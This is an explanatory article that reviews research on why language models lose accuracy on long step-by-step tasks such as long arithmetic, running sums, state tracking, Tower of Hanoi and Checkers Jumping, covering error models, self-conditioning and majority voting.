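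which is proportional to c^(−q). The geometry gives the same answer. Once the errors spread far beyond the threshold, the chance of landing within it depends on the volume of a q-dimensional ball whose radius, relative to the spread, shrinks as 1/c. The paper's appendix derives this expansion, but its main text prints an exponent twice as large, c^(−2q). For q = 2, doubling a long task therefore cuts accuracy to about a quarter, and not to a sixteenth. A power of c eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, and the two columns cross a second time just above c = 1,000, where both accuracies are about 1%.

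### Eight tasks and 200,000 prompts

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. They usually ran 200 prompts at each length, and about 200,000 in total. The tasks were:

- reversing a list
- applying a chain of steps of the form "multiply by A, add B" to a small number
- the dynamic-programming problem from *Faith and Fate*
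- the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle at the centre of a dispute over whether reasoning collapses
- plain addition
- addition by a prescribed algorithm
- binary addition
- multiplying 7,869 by numbers of increasing length

The formula fitted well almost everywhere, though it overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists. On the fitted curves, list reversal accuracy falls to 50% at about 66 elements for Flash and about 170 for Pro. Multiplication accuracy falls to 50% at only 8 digits for Flash and 12 for Pro.

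The dynamic-programming result bears most directly on *Faith and Fate*. The prompt included complete pseudocode, so the models didn't have to find a method, yet accuracy still fell along the predicted curve. Accuracy on the chain of small calculations also followed the curve, although some researchers had thought transformers couldn't perform this kind of composition. Limits on what a model can compute in a single pass do not necessarily apply when it writes out its reasoning.

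### Why plain addition broke the formula

In one case, no choice of r and q could reproduce the results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro added two numbers of equal length, its accuracy varied erratically with the number of digits. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different algorithms at different lengths. If so, there would be no single set of slightly wrong weights to describe, and the first assumption would fail.

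*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which small networks learned several distinct algorithms for the same task.

To test the suspicion, Raju and Netrapalli made the models follow one procedure at every length. The prompt avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split both numbers into digits, reverse the two lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, resolve the carries, reverse the result and join the digits into a number. All three models, including Pro, now followed the formula.

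*AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined the mistakes of leading models in long addition and traced most of them to two sources. In a misalignment, the model shifts one number relative to the other and adds digits from different columns. In a close-carry error, it carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, these made up 92.4% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5.

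Misalignments often rose and fell periodically with the length of the numbers, possibly because of how a model splits numbers into tokens. For example, a tokenizer that groups digits in threes leaves zero, one or two digits over, depending on the length. Accuracy could then rise and fall with length even if the model always used the same algorithm. Pairing the digits explicitly would prevent misalignment, so the good fit afterwards supports either explanation. Classifying the methods in Pro's written reasoning at each length would be a more direct test.

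*AI-rithmetic* also differs from Raju and Netrapalli on whether errors are independent. Its close-carry errors were largely consistent with a constant chance p of failure at each close-carry column, which gives LeCun's formula, (1 − p)^n, with n counting only those columns. About one column in five has a close carry when the digits are random. Raju and Netrapalli, by contrast, found that a constant error rate per output token fits their data badly. The results may conflict partly because they count different things, since close carries are only one source of error and misalignments affect many columns at once.

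### Tagging each digit

If irrelevant tokens cause the errors, then labels that make the right tokens easier to find should help. Raju and Netrapalli therefore asked Flash to multiply numbers as polynomials, in which every digit carries a power of x that marks its place. For 34 × 25, the model writes 34 as 4 + 3x and 25 as 5 + 2x. The product is

20 + 23x + 6x²

The model then resolves the carries. It writes 0 and carries 2 from 20, writes 5 and carries 2 from 23 + 2 = 25, and adds the last 2 to 6 to get 8, so the answer is 850.

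Flash's accuracy now falls to 50% at about 17 digits on the fitted curves, up from about 8. With the ordinary prompt, the stronger Pro fell to 50% at a shorter length than that. The powers of x work much like the index hints that helped small transformers find the digits of a column.

But the new prompt changed more than the tags. Under the ordinary prompt, the model had to list the partial products and then add these long numbers together. Under the polynomial prompt, it had to collect the products for each place first and handle the carries in a separate pass. The polynomial prompt also includes two instructions to check the conversions carefully. Any of these changes could have helped. A fairer comparison would use the same polynomial procedure with and without the tags.

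### Does a good fit establish the cause?

A curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many smooth declines, so a good fit is little evidence for the proposed mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted just as well on average when they let the variance grow with c, as it would if the attention errors were independent, instead of c². They preferred c² because it gave smaller values of q, which they found easier to interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens.

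The fitted values don't bear out that interpretation very well:

| Task | q for Flash | q for DeepSeek R1 | q for Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| List reversal | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Chain of small calculations | 13.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Dynamic programming | 11.1 | 4.2 | 13.6 |
| Binary addition | 9.5 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Addition by a prescribed algorithm | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.56 |
| Multiplication | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

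In binary addition, each digit has only one wrong alternative, yet q lies between 5 and 10. In the chain of small calculations, q is 14 for one model and 1 for another. For Pro's prescribed addition it is 0.56, which makes little sense as the number of directions in which an output can go wrong. Errors in the intermediate reasoning could explain some of the large values, but q would then describe the shape of the curve more than anything countable in the model.

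The same curve can also be explained without attention. If each problem has a breaking length beyond which the model fails, then accuracy at length c is the share of breaking lengths above c, whatever causes the failure. If the logarithm of the breaking length follows a bell curve with a median of 120 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.55, the predicted accuracies stay within five percentage points of the attention model's at all five lengths in the earlier table. With 200 prompts per length, chance alone can move a measured accuracy near 50% by seven points, which is more than the gap between the two predictions. Hou and colleagues, who also had Gemini 2.5 Pro add long numbers, fitted another formula to their results.

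Evidence from inside a model is worth more here than another good fit. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, adds three 10-digit numbers. They found that its activations vary smoothly with a quantity they call carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential for a carry into the hundreds is

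14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some random noise and then rounds it down to get the carry. If the true potential is 1.96, the correct carry is 1, but if the noise adds 0.05, the model carries 2 and the digit comes out one too high. Errors did cluster where the potential was close to a whole number. When the model wrote a wrong digit, the correct column sum and carry potential were often still readable from its activations, and Wen and colleagues used them to correct many of the mistakes.

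This is good support for a threshold. It doesn't show that the noise comes from attention or that it grows with length, since all the numbers had ten digits.

The same account also fails for multiplication, at least in small models that answer without written working. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to five models of up to about 3 billion parameters. For Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy rounding model predicted errors in 2-digit by 2-digit problems worse than a flat line did. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. In the highest columns, by contrast, most wrong digits were off by one, as they would be after a missed or extra carry.

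The tens-digit pattern was weaker in two related models and absent in Llama and Gemma. Where it occurs, errors are much more likely in some directions than others, whereas Raju and Netrapalli assume for simplicity that all q directions are equally likely. A decisive test of their mechanism would measure how much attention goes to irrelevant tokens as a task gets longer, and check whether reducing it changes the length at which the model starts to fail. DeepSeek R1's weights are public, so researchers could run this test on a model that the formula already fits.

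### Why small transformers fail to learn multiplication

Some models fail at multiplication because they never learn the method, which accumulated noise can't explain. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 4-digit by 4-digit products. After ordinary training on questions and answers, its accuracy was below 1%, even on its training problems. A 12-layer model did no better. About 81% of the individual digits were right, and the model had learned the digits at both ends of the product but never those in the middle, the same pattern that *Faith and Fate* had found in much larger models.

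The middle columns of the multiplication contain the most products, up to four each, compared with one in the units column. A middle digit depends on all the products in its column and the carry from lower columns. Bai and colleagues trained the same small architecture to 100% accuracy with implicit chain of thought, in which training starts with the full written working and removes a little more each round until only the question and answer remain. In the successful model, the first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier tokens, and the second layer collects those needed for each column.

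To check that the failed model lacked this, Bai and colleagues repeated ordinary training but also required the model to predict, at each digit of the answer, the running sum for that column, including the incoming carry. In 34 × 25 these sums are 20, 25 and 8. The last digit of each sum goes in the answer, and any remaining digits are carried. With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99%. The architecture could therefore carry out the method, but ordinary training got stuck before finding it. Greater size may also help, since Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95%.

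Bai and colleagues blame the long-range dependencies between digits. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line. Wei places the product of every pair of binary digits in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this step from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then repeated the step, rounding every cell to a whole number each time, and multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error in the samples tested.

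The grid makes the task easier by supplying all the partial products and putting them in useful places. Transformers trained on the same grid also predicted single steps perfectly, with the same rounding, but their accuracy fell to zero on numbers longer than those in training. Wei concludes that they can't repeat the step stably. However, the perfect single-step scores came from training, where the grids were small. Wei also points out that softmax spreads attention differently on a larger grid, so the transformers may get even a single step wrong there. If so, they failed because they had learned a step that works only at familiar sizes, rather than because they had to repeat it.

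### Arithmetic with and without written working

Large models can multiply much better when they write out their reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared leading models of that year, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% |
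| GPT-5 | Maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | None | 74.6% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Maximal | 92.4% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% |

GPT-5 has evidently learned to multiply, since it gets nearly everything right when it can write down enough steps. Its 14.2% accuracy with minimal reasoning mostly reflects how little of the procedure fits into a few passes. Pattern matching may well play a larger part with minimal reasoning, because the model has to produce each digit without first computing the digits it depends on.

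Researchers also disagree about how models add without written steps. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes one group that finds structured procedures inside language models and another that finds a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover some inputs. The second group points out that models good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits.

Bolton and colleagues note that newer models do better and often pass long calculations to software. Long addition without software has remained harder for models than its simplicity suggests. In November 2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* still listed carrying digits as a difficulty for frontier reasoning models, citing work from earlier that year.

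## Keeping a running sum when the plan is given

When a language model gets a long multiplication wrong, it is hard to tell whether it lacked the method or made a mistake carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues made the first explanation much less likely by giving the model both the plan and the facts. Their prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total that starts at 0.

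Suppose alarm is 88, coach is −31 and doubt is −64. The table shows three turns with one word each, and its last column shows a run that goes wrong in the second turn.

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Run with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 58 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −6 |

The total is the state, so after the mistake the run stays off by 1. Sinha and colleagues measure accuracy in three ways:

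- **Step accuracy** is the share of runs in which a single lookup and addition is right, given the total the model started from.
- **Turn accuracy** is the same measure for a whole turn, which may contain several words.
- **Task accuracy** is the share of runs with no mistake so far.

In turn 3 the model correctly subtracts 64 from 58, so the turn counts as correct for both step and turn accuracy. The run still counts as failed for task accuracy, as it has since turn 2. The horizon length is the point at which task accuracy falls below 50%.

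### Larger models usually last longer

Sinha and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, 100 times each. The models received one word per turn and had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant turn accuracy of about 95.5% would produce that result, since 0.955^15 is about 0.5.

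Within both families, the horizon grew with model size. The prompt contains the dictionary, so larger models' ability to store more facts gives them no advantage here. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger network may contain several circuits for the same operation, whose errors partly average out, though they did not look inside the models to check.

Part of the trend may come from formatting. An answer counted as wrong if it contained anything but a number between its tags, and the smaller models broke this rule more often. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote out the whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90". Sinha and colleagues put format failures at around 10% in most models and consider that low. It is low compared with the failures after many turns, but not with an error rate of 4.5% per turn.

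The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they did only half of each step, either looking up words or adding two given numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to add them to a running total, accuracy declined slowly but stayed much higher than on the full task. The difficulty seems to come from finding a number and updating a state at the same time.

Models can keep track of a simpler state for much longer. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a counter, copy a code, add two numbers and spot codes it had seen before. It made no counter errors in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. However, continuing a count that always rises by 1 takes very little computation. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model got the counter wrong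 in all 20 runs, while the error rate for codes and sums hardly changed.

Increasing model size helped less consistently in the ledger task. In ten preliminary runs per model, the median first failure came at about step 32 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 148 for the 8-billion, 173 for the 14-billion and 101 for the 32-billion.

### Editing the model's past answers

In the running sum, turn accuracy also fell as a run went on. Either the growing context or the model's own mistakes in it might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with an error-free history, the longer context is the cause. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, context length cannot explain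 the further drop, because the histories are all the same length.

Both effects appeared, but only the first shrank with scale. With a flawless history, three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all without thinking) were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy still dropped as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues attribute this self-conditioning to the way language models train. A model learns to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong answers, another one is likely. The same ability lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and larger models are better at it.

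A simple feedback model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the error rate is a when the history is flawless, and rises by b times the share w of wrong answers so far. The share then settles where w = a + b × w, so

w = a / (1 − b)

If a is 1%, the long-run share of wrong turns is 2% when b is 0.5 and 10% when b is 0.9. If b reaches 1, the share keeps growing until something else limits it.

Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B makes its first mistake so early, because the history contains no mistakes until then. It lowers turn accuracy after the first error but does not change task accuracy or horizon length. In a running sum, one error already makes the total wrong, so self-conditioning only makes a failed run worse. It matters more in tasks where a model could still recover from an error.

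Later experiments give partial support. Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, used finite-state machines, with rules such as "from cat, on action red, go to desk". The prompt listed all the rules, and the model had to name the new state after each action. In the smaller Qwen models, turn accuracy fell over time, even though each turn was scored from the state the model had previously named, right or wrong. Samiei and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, but they did not edit the history, so the longer context could also be the cause.

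Serval edited the history by adding 10 to the counter in one past answer. All 20 runs continued counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. The edit shows that an error persists, but not that it causes new ones, since the model counted correctly from the altered number. The error rate for codes and sums was 1.3 to 1.5 times as high in the second half of the ledger as in the first, a rise small enough to be chance. But fewer than 1% of those answers were wrong, so the model had few errors to imitate.

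Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures of AI agents. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. In one of these failures, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers made these judgements by hand, and an agent may also repeat an action because it can't find a better one.

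### Why thinking models were spared

Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, trains thinking models to write out long reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues propose two causes. Reinforcement learning may weaken the models' tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the reasoning after each turn, which may help because the model then works on the next turn without it.

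They also noticed that the models' working did not refer back to earlier answers. Taken literally, this means the models added up all the words from the beginning at every turn, since the running total appears only in those answers. A model that does this avoids carrying earlier errors into later totals, but it also isn't carrying a state from one turn to the next.

Ordinary chain of thought did not give the same protection. The Gemma3 models stopped writing any working unless their earlier working stayed in the history. When Sinha and colleagues filled the history with computer-generated working that contained mistakes, accuracy fell as before. This does not show which of the two causes is responsible, because the Gemma models differed from the thinking models in both respects. The personal blog post *AI Hedonic Treadmill* (2025) reported a rerun of the original code with thinking on, in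 which GLM-4 32B got 93% of 500-step runs right and GPT-OSS-120B got 49%.

Deleting intermediate work can also ruin a run. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B compute MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint in 64 rounds. Tools did the arithmetic in 196 calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next. It got the fingerprint right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one. If all 196 calls had to be right, that implies about one error per 400 calls. Another 71 runs, some abandoned during development, produced no fingerprint.

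Without its earlier reasoning in the context, the model usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. It also failed when Pai and Xian moved the same text from the model's reasoning channel to its visible messages, so it evidently needed the information in its usual layout.

### Removing history, self-checking and voting

For models without thinking, Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma3-12B then stayed accurate for longer, and it did better the fewer turns it saw. This works because the model needs only the last total and the next word. Dropping old turns removes earlier mistakes but also shortens the context, so the improvement does not show how much of the harm came from old mistakes and how much from length.

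Asking models to check themselves was less successful. At each turn, the prompt included an instruction to verify the previous total and, if necessary, recompute the whole sum. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

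Majority voting also helped only slightly. Gemma3-12B answered each turn many times without writing out its steps, using about as many tokens in total as chain of thought would have needed, and the most common answer was used. If a model cannot look up two words and add their values in a single pass, most of its answers will be wrong, so voting helps little.

In the MD5 experiment, when a second copy of the model replaced the arithmetic tools, a vote among three answers removed most of that copy's mistakes. Voting did not reduce the errors of the copy that carried the state, which sometimes put the four numbers in the wrong order or left out calls. Seven of the long runs that failed skipped the same stretch, from round 40 to round 47, which no successful run skipped.

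Correcting the history fully repairs an error only if the state exists nowhere else. In the running sum, the last total is the state, so replacing a wrong total with the right one corrects both the history and the state. But an agent's mistake may also have changed a file or a database. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over.

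When Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value, the new model filled in 44% of the next entries correctly, compared with 50% with the original history. The plan still contained the wrong value, and the edited history gave less sign of it. With a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the right value, the model filled in 66% correctly, compared with 51% with a note that contained no information. The rewritten history and the truthful note also differ in who seems to be speaking and where the text appears, so honesty may not explain the whole difference.

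### Thousands of words in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The thinking models of 2025 did far better. If every word is a separate step that depends on the one before, and errors are independent, these lengths translate into error rates:

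| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The figures are rough because each model had only 20 to 50 runs. If GPT-5's true accuracy at 2,176 words was 70%, its error rate would be one in 6,100 words, and if it was 90%, the rate would be one in 20,700.

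The assumption that the steps depend on each other is also doubtful. Sinha and colleagues point out that a transformer can in theory add up a list in parallel, with a fixed number of layers. A thinking model could do something even simpler and count how often each word occurs, then multiply, since each of the 100 words in the dictionary appears about 22 times in a list of 2,176. The experiment with one word per turn avoids this problem because the model has to give a total before it sees the next word.

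As a harder test, Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with 2×2 matrices, which the model had to multiply in the given order. Without written working, no model could multiply even two of them. As before, thinking helped substantially. The model can't get the answer by counting how often each matrix occurs, because the order matters, but later steps are harder because the entries in the product gain roughly three digits for every four matrices.

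How the words are split across turns also matters, but the effect differs between models. For the same total number of words, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with very short or very long turns and worst with turns of intermediate length.

### Tests with fewer shortcuts

This kind of counting doesn't work for a finite-state machine, because the effect of an action depends on the current state. As with the running sum, Samiei and colleagues found that larger Qwen models stayed accurate for more turns and that accuracy collapsed when the models had to apply two actions per turn without reasoning. Reasoning restored much of the lost accuracy.

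More surprisingly, a machine with many actions was harder than one with many states. With 40 states and two actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes in 50 steps. With two states and 40 actions, it completed only about half of the runs, which corresponds to a turn accuracy of 98.6%. Both machines have 80 rules. Samiei and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble picking the right rule from 40 that start with the same state. This would be a failure to find the data for a step, much like the misread columns in long addition, rather than a failure to remember the state.

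Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open-weight models arithmetic procedures with lines such as "S6 = S5 × S3". Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. The average stayed as high as 20% because it combines very strong and very weak models; a single constant error rate per step that gives 63% after 5 steps would leave almost no correct answers after 95. In models that showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%.

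Most first errors were arithmetic mistakes, but as the procedures got longer, the share caused by wrong operands or skipped steps rose from 22.5% to 36.3%. Accuracy also fell when a step needed a result from several lines earlier. The simplest procedures contain a shortcut. If every step is an addition and uses only the latest result, each step adds the same number y, so the answer after 95 steps is x + 95y. Panda and colleagues found that models did much better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, which this shortcut may partly explain.

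*An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested four models on 116 random Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a table of rules. The models carried out one move per turn and explained each part of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 moves onwards.

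The strongest models of late 2026 can go much further. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave models a list in which pairs of five people swap rooms, and asked where everyone ended up. A model could combine neighbouring swaps in parallel, as some small transformers did with permutations. But if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. The models could reason in writing but not run code. With 1,000 swaps, they solved this many of five lists:

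| Model | Lists solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |

Five successes out of five are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of only 55%, which corresponds to about one error per 1,670 swaps. One of the lists also returns everyone to their starting room, so a model could solve it without following any swaps.

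Some failures were not execution errors. Nemotron-3-Ultra hit its output limit before answering on every list, and Qwen3.5-397B just repeated the starting rooms. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B had more typical difficulties on a similar task. Without written reasoning, it solved 3 of 100 problems with two rearrangements. With reasoning, it was perfect at 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements, and it followed the whole sequence correctly in 23 of 25 runs at 64, 6 of 8 at 128 and 1 of 4 at 256. Its horizon was probably between 128 and 256, though there were too few long runs to locate it precisely.

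Lee then had the models list only who swapped with whom, 50 lines at a time, while a short program kept track of the rooms. Of the ten models tested this way with 1,000 swaps, eight solved every list, including the four that had solved none on their own. Reading the swaps had therefore not been the problem for those four. Reading was easy in this test, since a simple text-matching program could do it just as well. The other two models, with only 4 billion parameters each, solved three of the five lists. One misread a single swap out of nearly 5,000, and the other misread two.

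Reading errors matter even more in longer runs. Lee trained a small add-on for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. With it, the model read 43,687 rearrangements in each of 299 texts without a mistake. In a second set of 299 texts, it misread one rearrangement, the 278th in its text. The program applied all the later rearrangements correctly, but to a wrong state, so its answer was wrong at every remaining position.

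## Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping

When a model tracks people swapping rooms or adds up a list, the input specifies every step. In a puzzle, the model also has to choose its moves, so it may again fail because it lacks a procedure for choosing them.

In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move there, the other n − 1 have to move to the middle peg, and then they have to move again, onto the largest. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

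Checkers Jumping uses a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. Red moves only right and blue only left, either by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes n² jumps. The checkers travel 2n(n + 1) cells in total and the jumps cover 2n² of them, which leaves 2n slides. Every solution therefore has n² + 2n moves, or (n + 1)² − 1. That is 24 moves for n = 4. For n = 15 it is 255, which is also the minimum for eight disks in Tower of Hanoi.

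A legal but unwise move does more harm in Checkers Jumping than in Tower of Hanoi. Hanoi stays solvable because the player can always move a disk back, but checkers can't move backward. With two checkers of each colour, the row starts as RR·BB. If one red checker slides right and the other follows it, the row becomes ·RRBB, and no checker can move.

### Where the reasoning models failed

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used these puzzles and two others to test reasoning models from early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings, DeepSeek-R1, a 32-billion-parameter relative of R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled. Each model gave 25 answers per puzzle size, and a simulator replayed the moves. An answer counted as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if it took more moves than necessary.

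On Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. On Checkers it collapsed at n = 4, where the solution takes only 24 moves. The models' reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew but shorter near the point of collapse, although the models were mostly far from their output limits. This drop in reasoning length was most pronounced in o3-mini.

Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves in Tower of Hanoi, so a sudden drop in accuracy is less surprising than it looks. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% at eight disks, which implies an error rate of about 0.7% per move. At that rate it would solve 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and a sample of 25 answers would often contain no correct solution.

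The position of the first error is harder to reconcile with a constant rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve. The standard twelve-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so the model failed on moves it could make correctly in the smaller puzzle. The larger puzzle must have raised the error rate from the start, much as longer inputs led to earlier errors in the looped transformers.

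Shojaee and colleagues also put a solving algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes, which they took as evidence that the models cannot reliably execute logical steps. This is a fair reading for Hanoi, although the algorithm was recursive and the model had to keep track of many nested calls. For Checkers, the prompt contained only a backtracking search, which tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

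### Which objections apply to which puzzle

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper makes three main objections, none of which explains the failures on Checkers Jumping.

At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen. Most of the models could write only 64,000 tokens, so the output limit matters only for Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before that point and suggests that the models cut their answers short. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

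In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the sizes above twelve and pointed to the models' first wrong moves. These typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list. Reluctance to write a long answer might still have made the models careless, which would fit their shorter reasoning. But this explanation is less plausible for Checkers Jumping, because a solution for n = 4 takes only about 240 tokens.

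The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable is correct but applies only to River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the original paper counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases. The models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 crossings.

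Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. The models did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Ignorance of the algorithm therefore can't explain the Hanoi failures. But a model may remember such a well-known program, and can write it without working out any of the 32,767 moves. Lawsen did not run this test on Checkers Jumping.

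The models most likely knew the procedure for Tower of Hanoi but failed to carry it out. Raju and Netrapalli reached the same conclusion when their attention-error formula fitted the results from a version with ten randomly labelled disks.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took on 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one:

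- If the previous move did not move disk 1 (the smallest), move disk 1 one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1.

The model returns a move and the resulting positions, which go into the next prompt. Each prompt leaves out the earlier history, so the context stays short and free of old mistakes, except that a wrong position would still be passed on.

MAKER therefore asks for several answers at each step and accepts the first one that leads every other by k votes. Suppose there are only two candidates, and each vote is right with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning, and swap right and wrong throughout. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer winning. Since the first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones and the second has k fewer, the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. This ratio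 is the same for every such pair, so the vote is right with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table shows what this means at a step accuracy of 99%.

| Lead required (k) | Error rate after voting | Horizon length | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 69 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 6,800 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 673,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million | 99% |

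Raising the lead k from 3 to 4 requires about a third more answers and makes the horizon 99 times longer, so the lead needed for a given success rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

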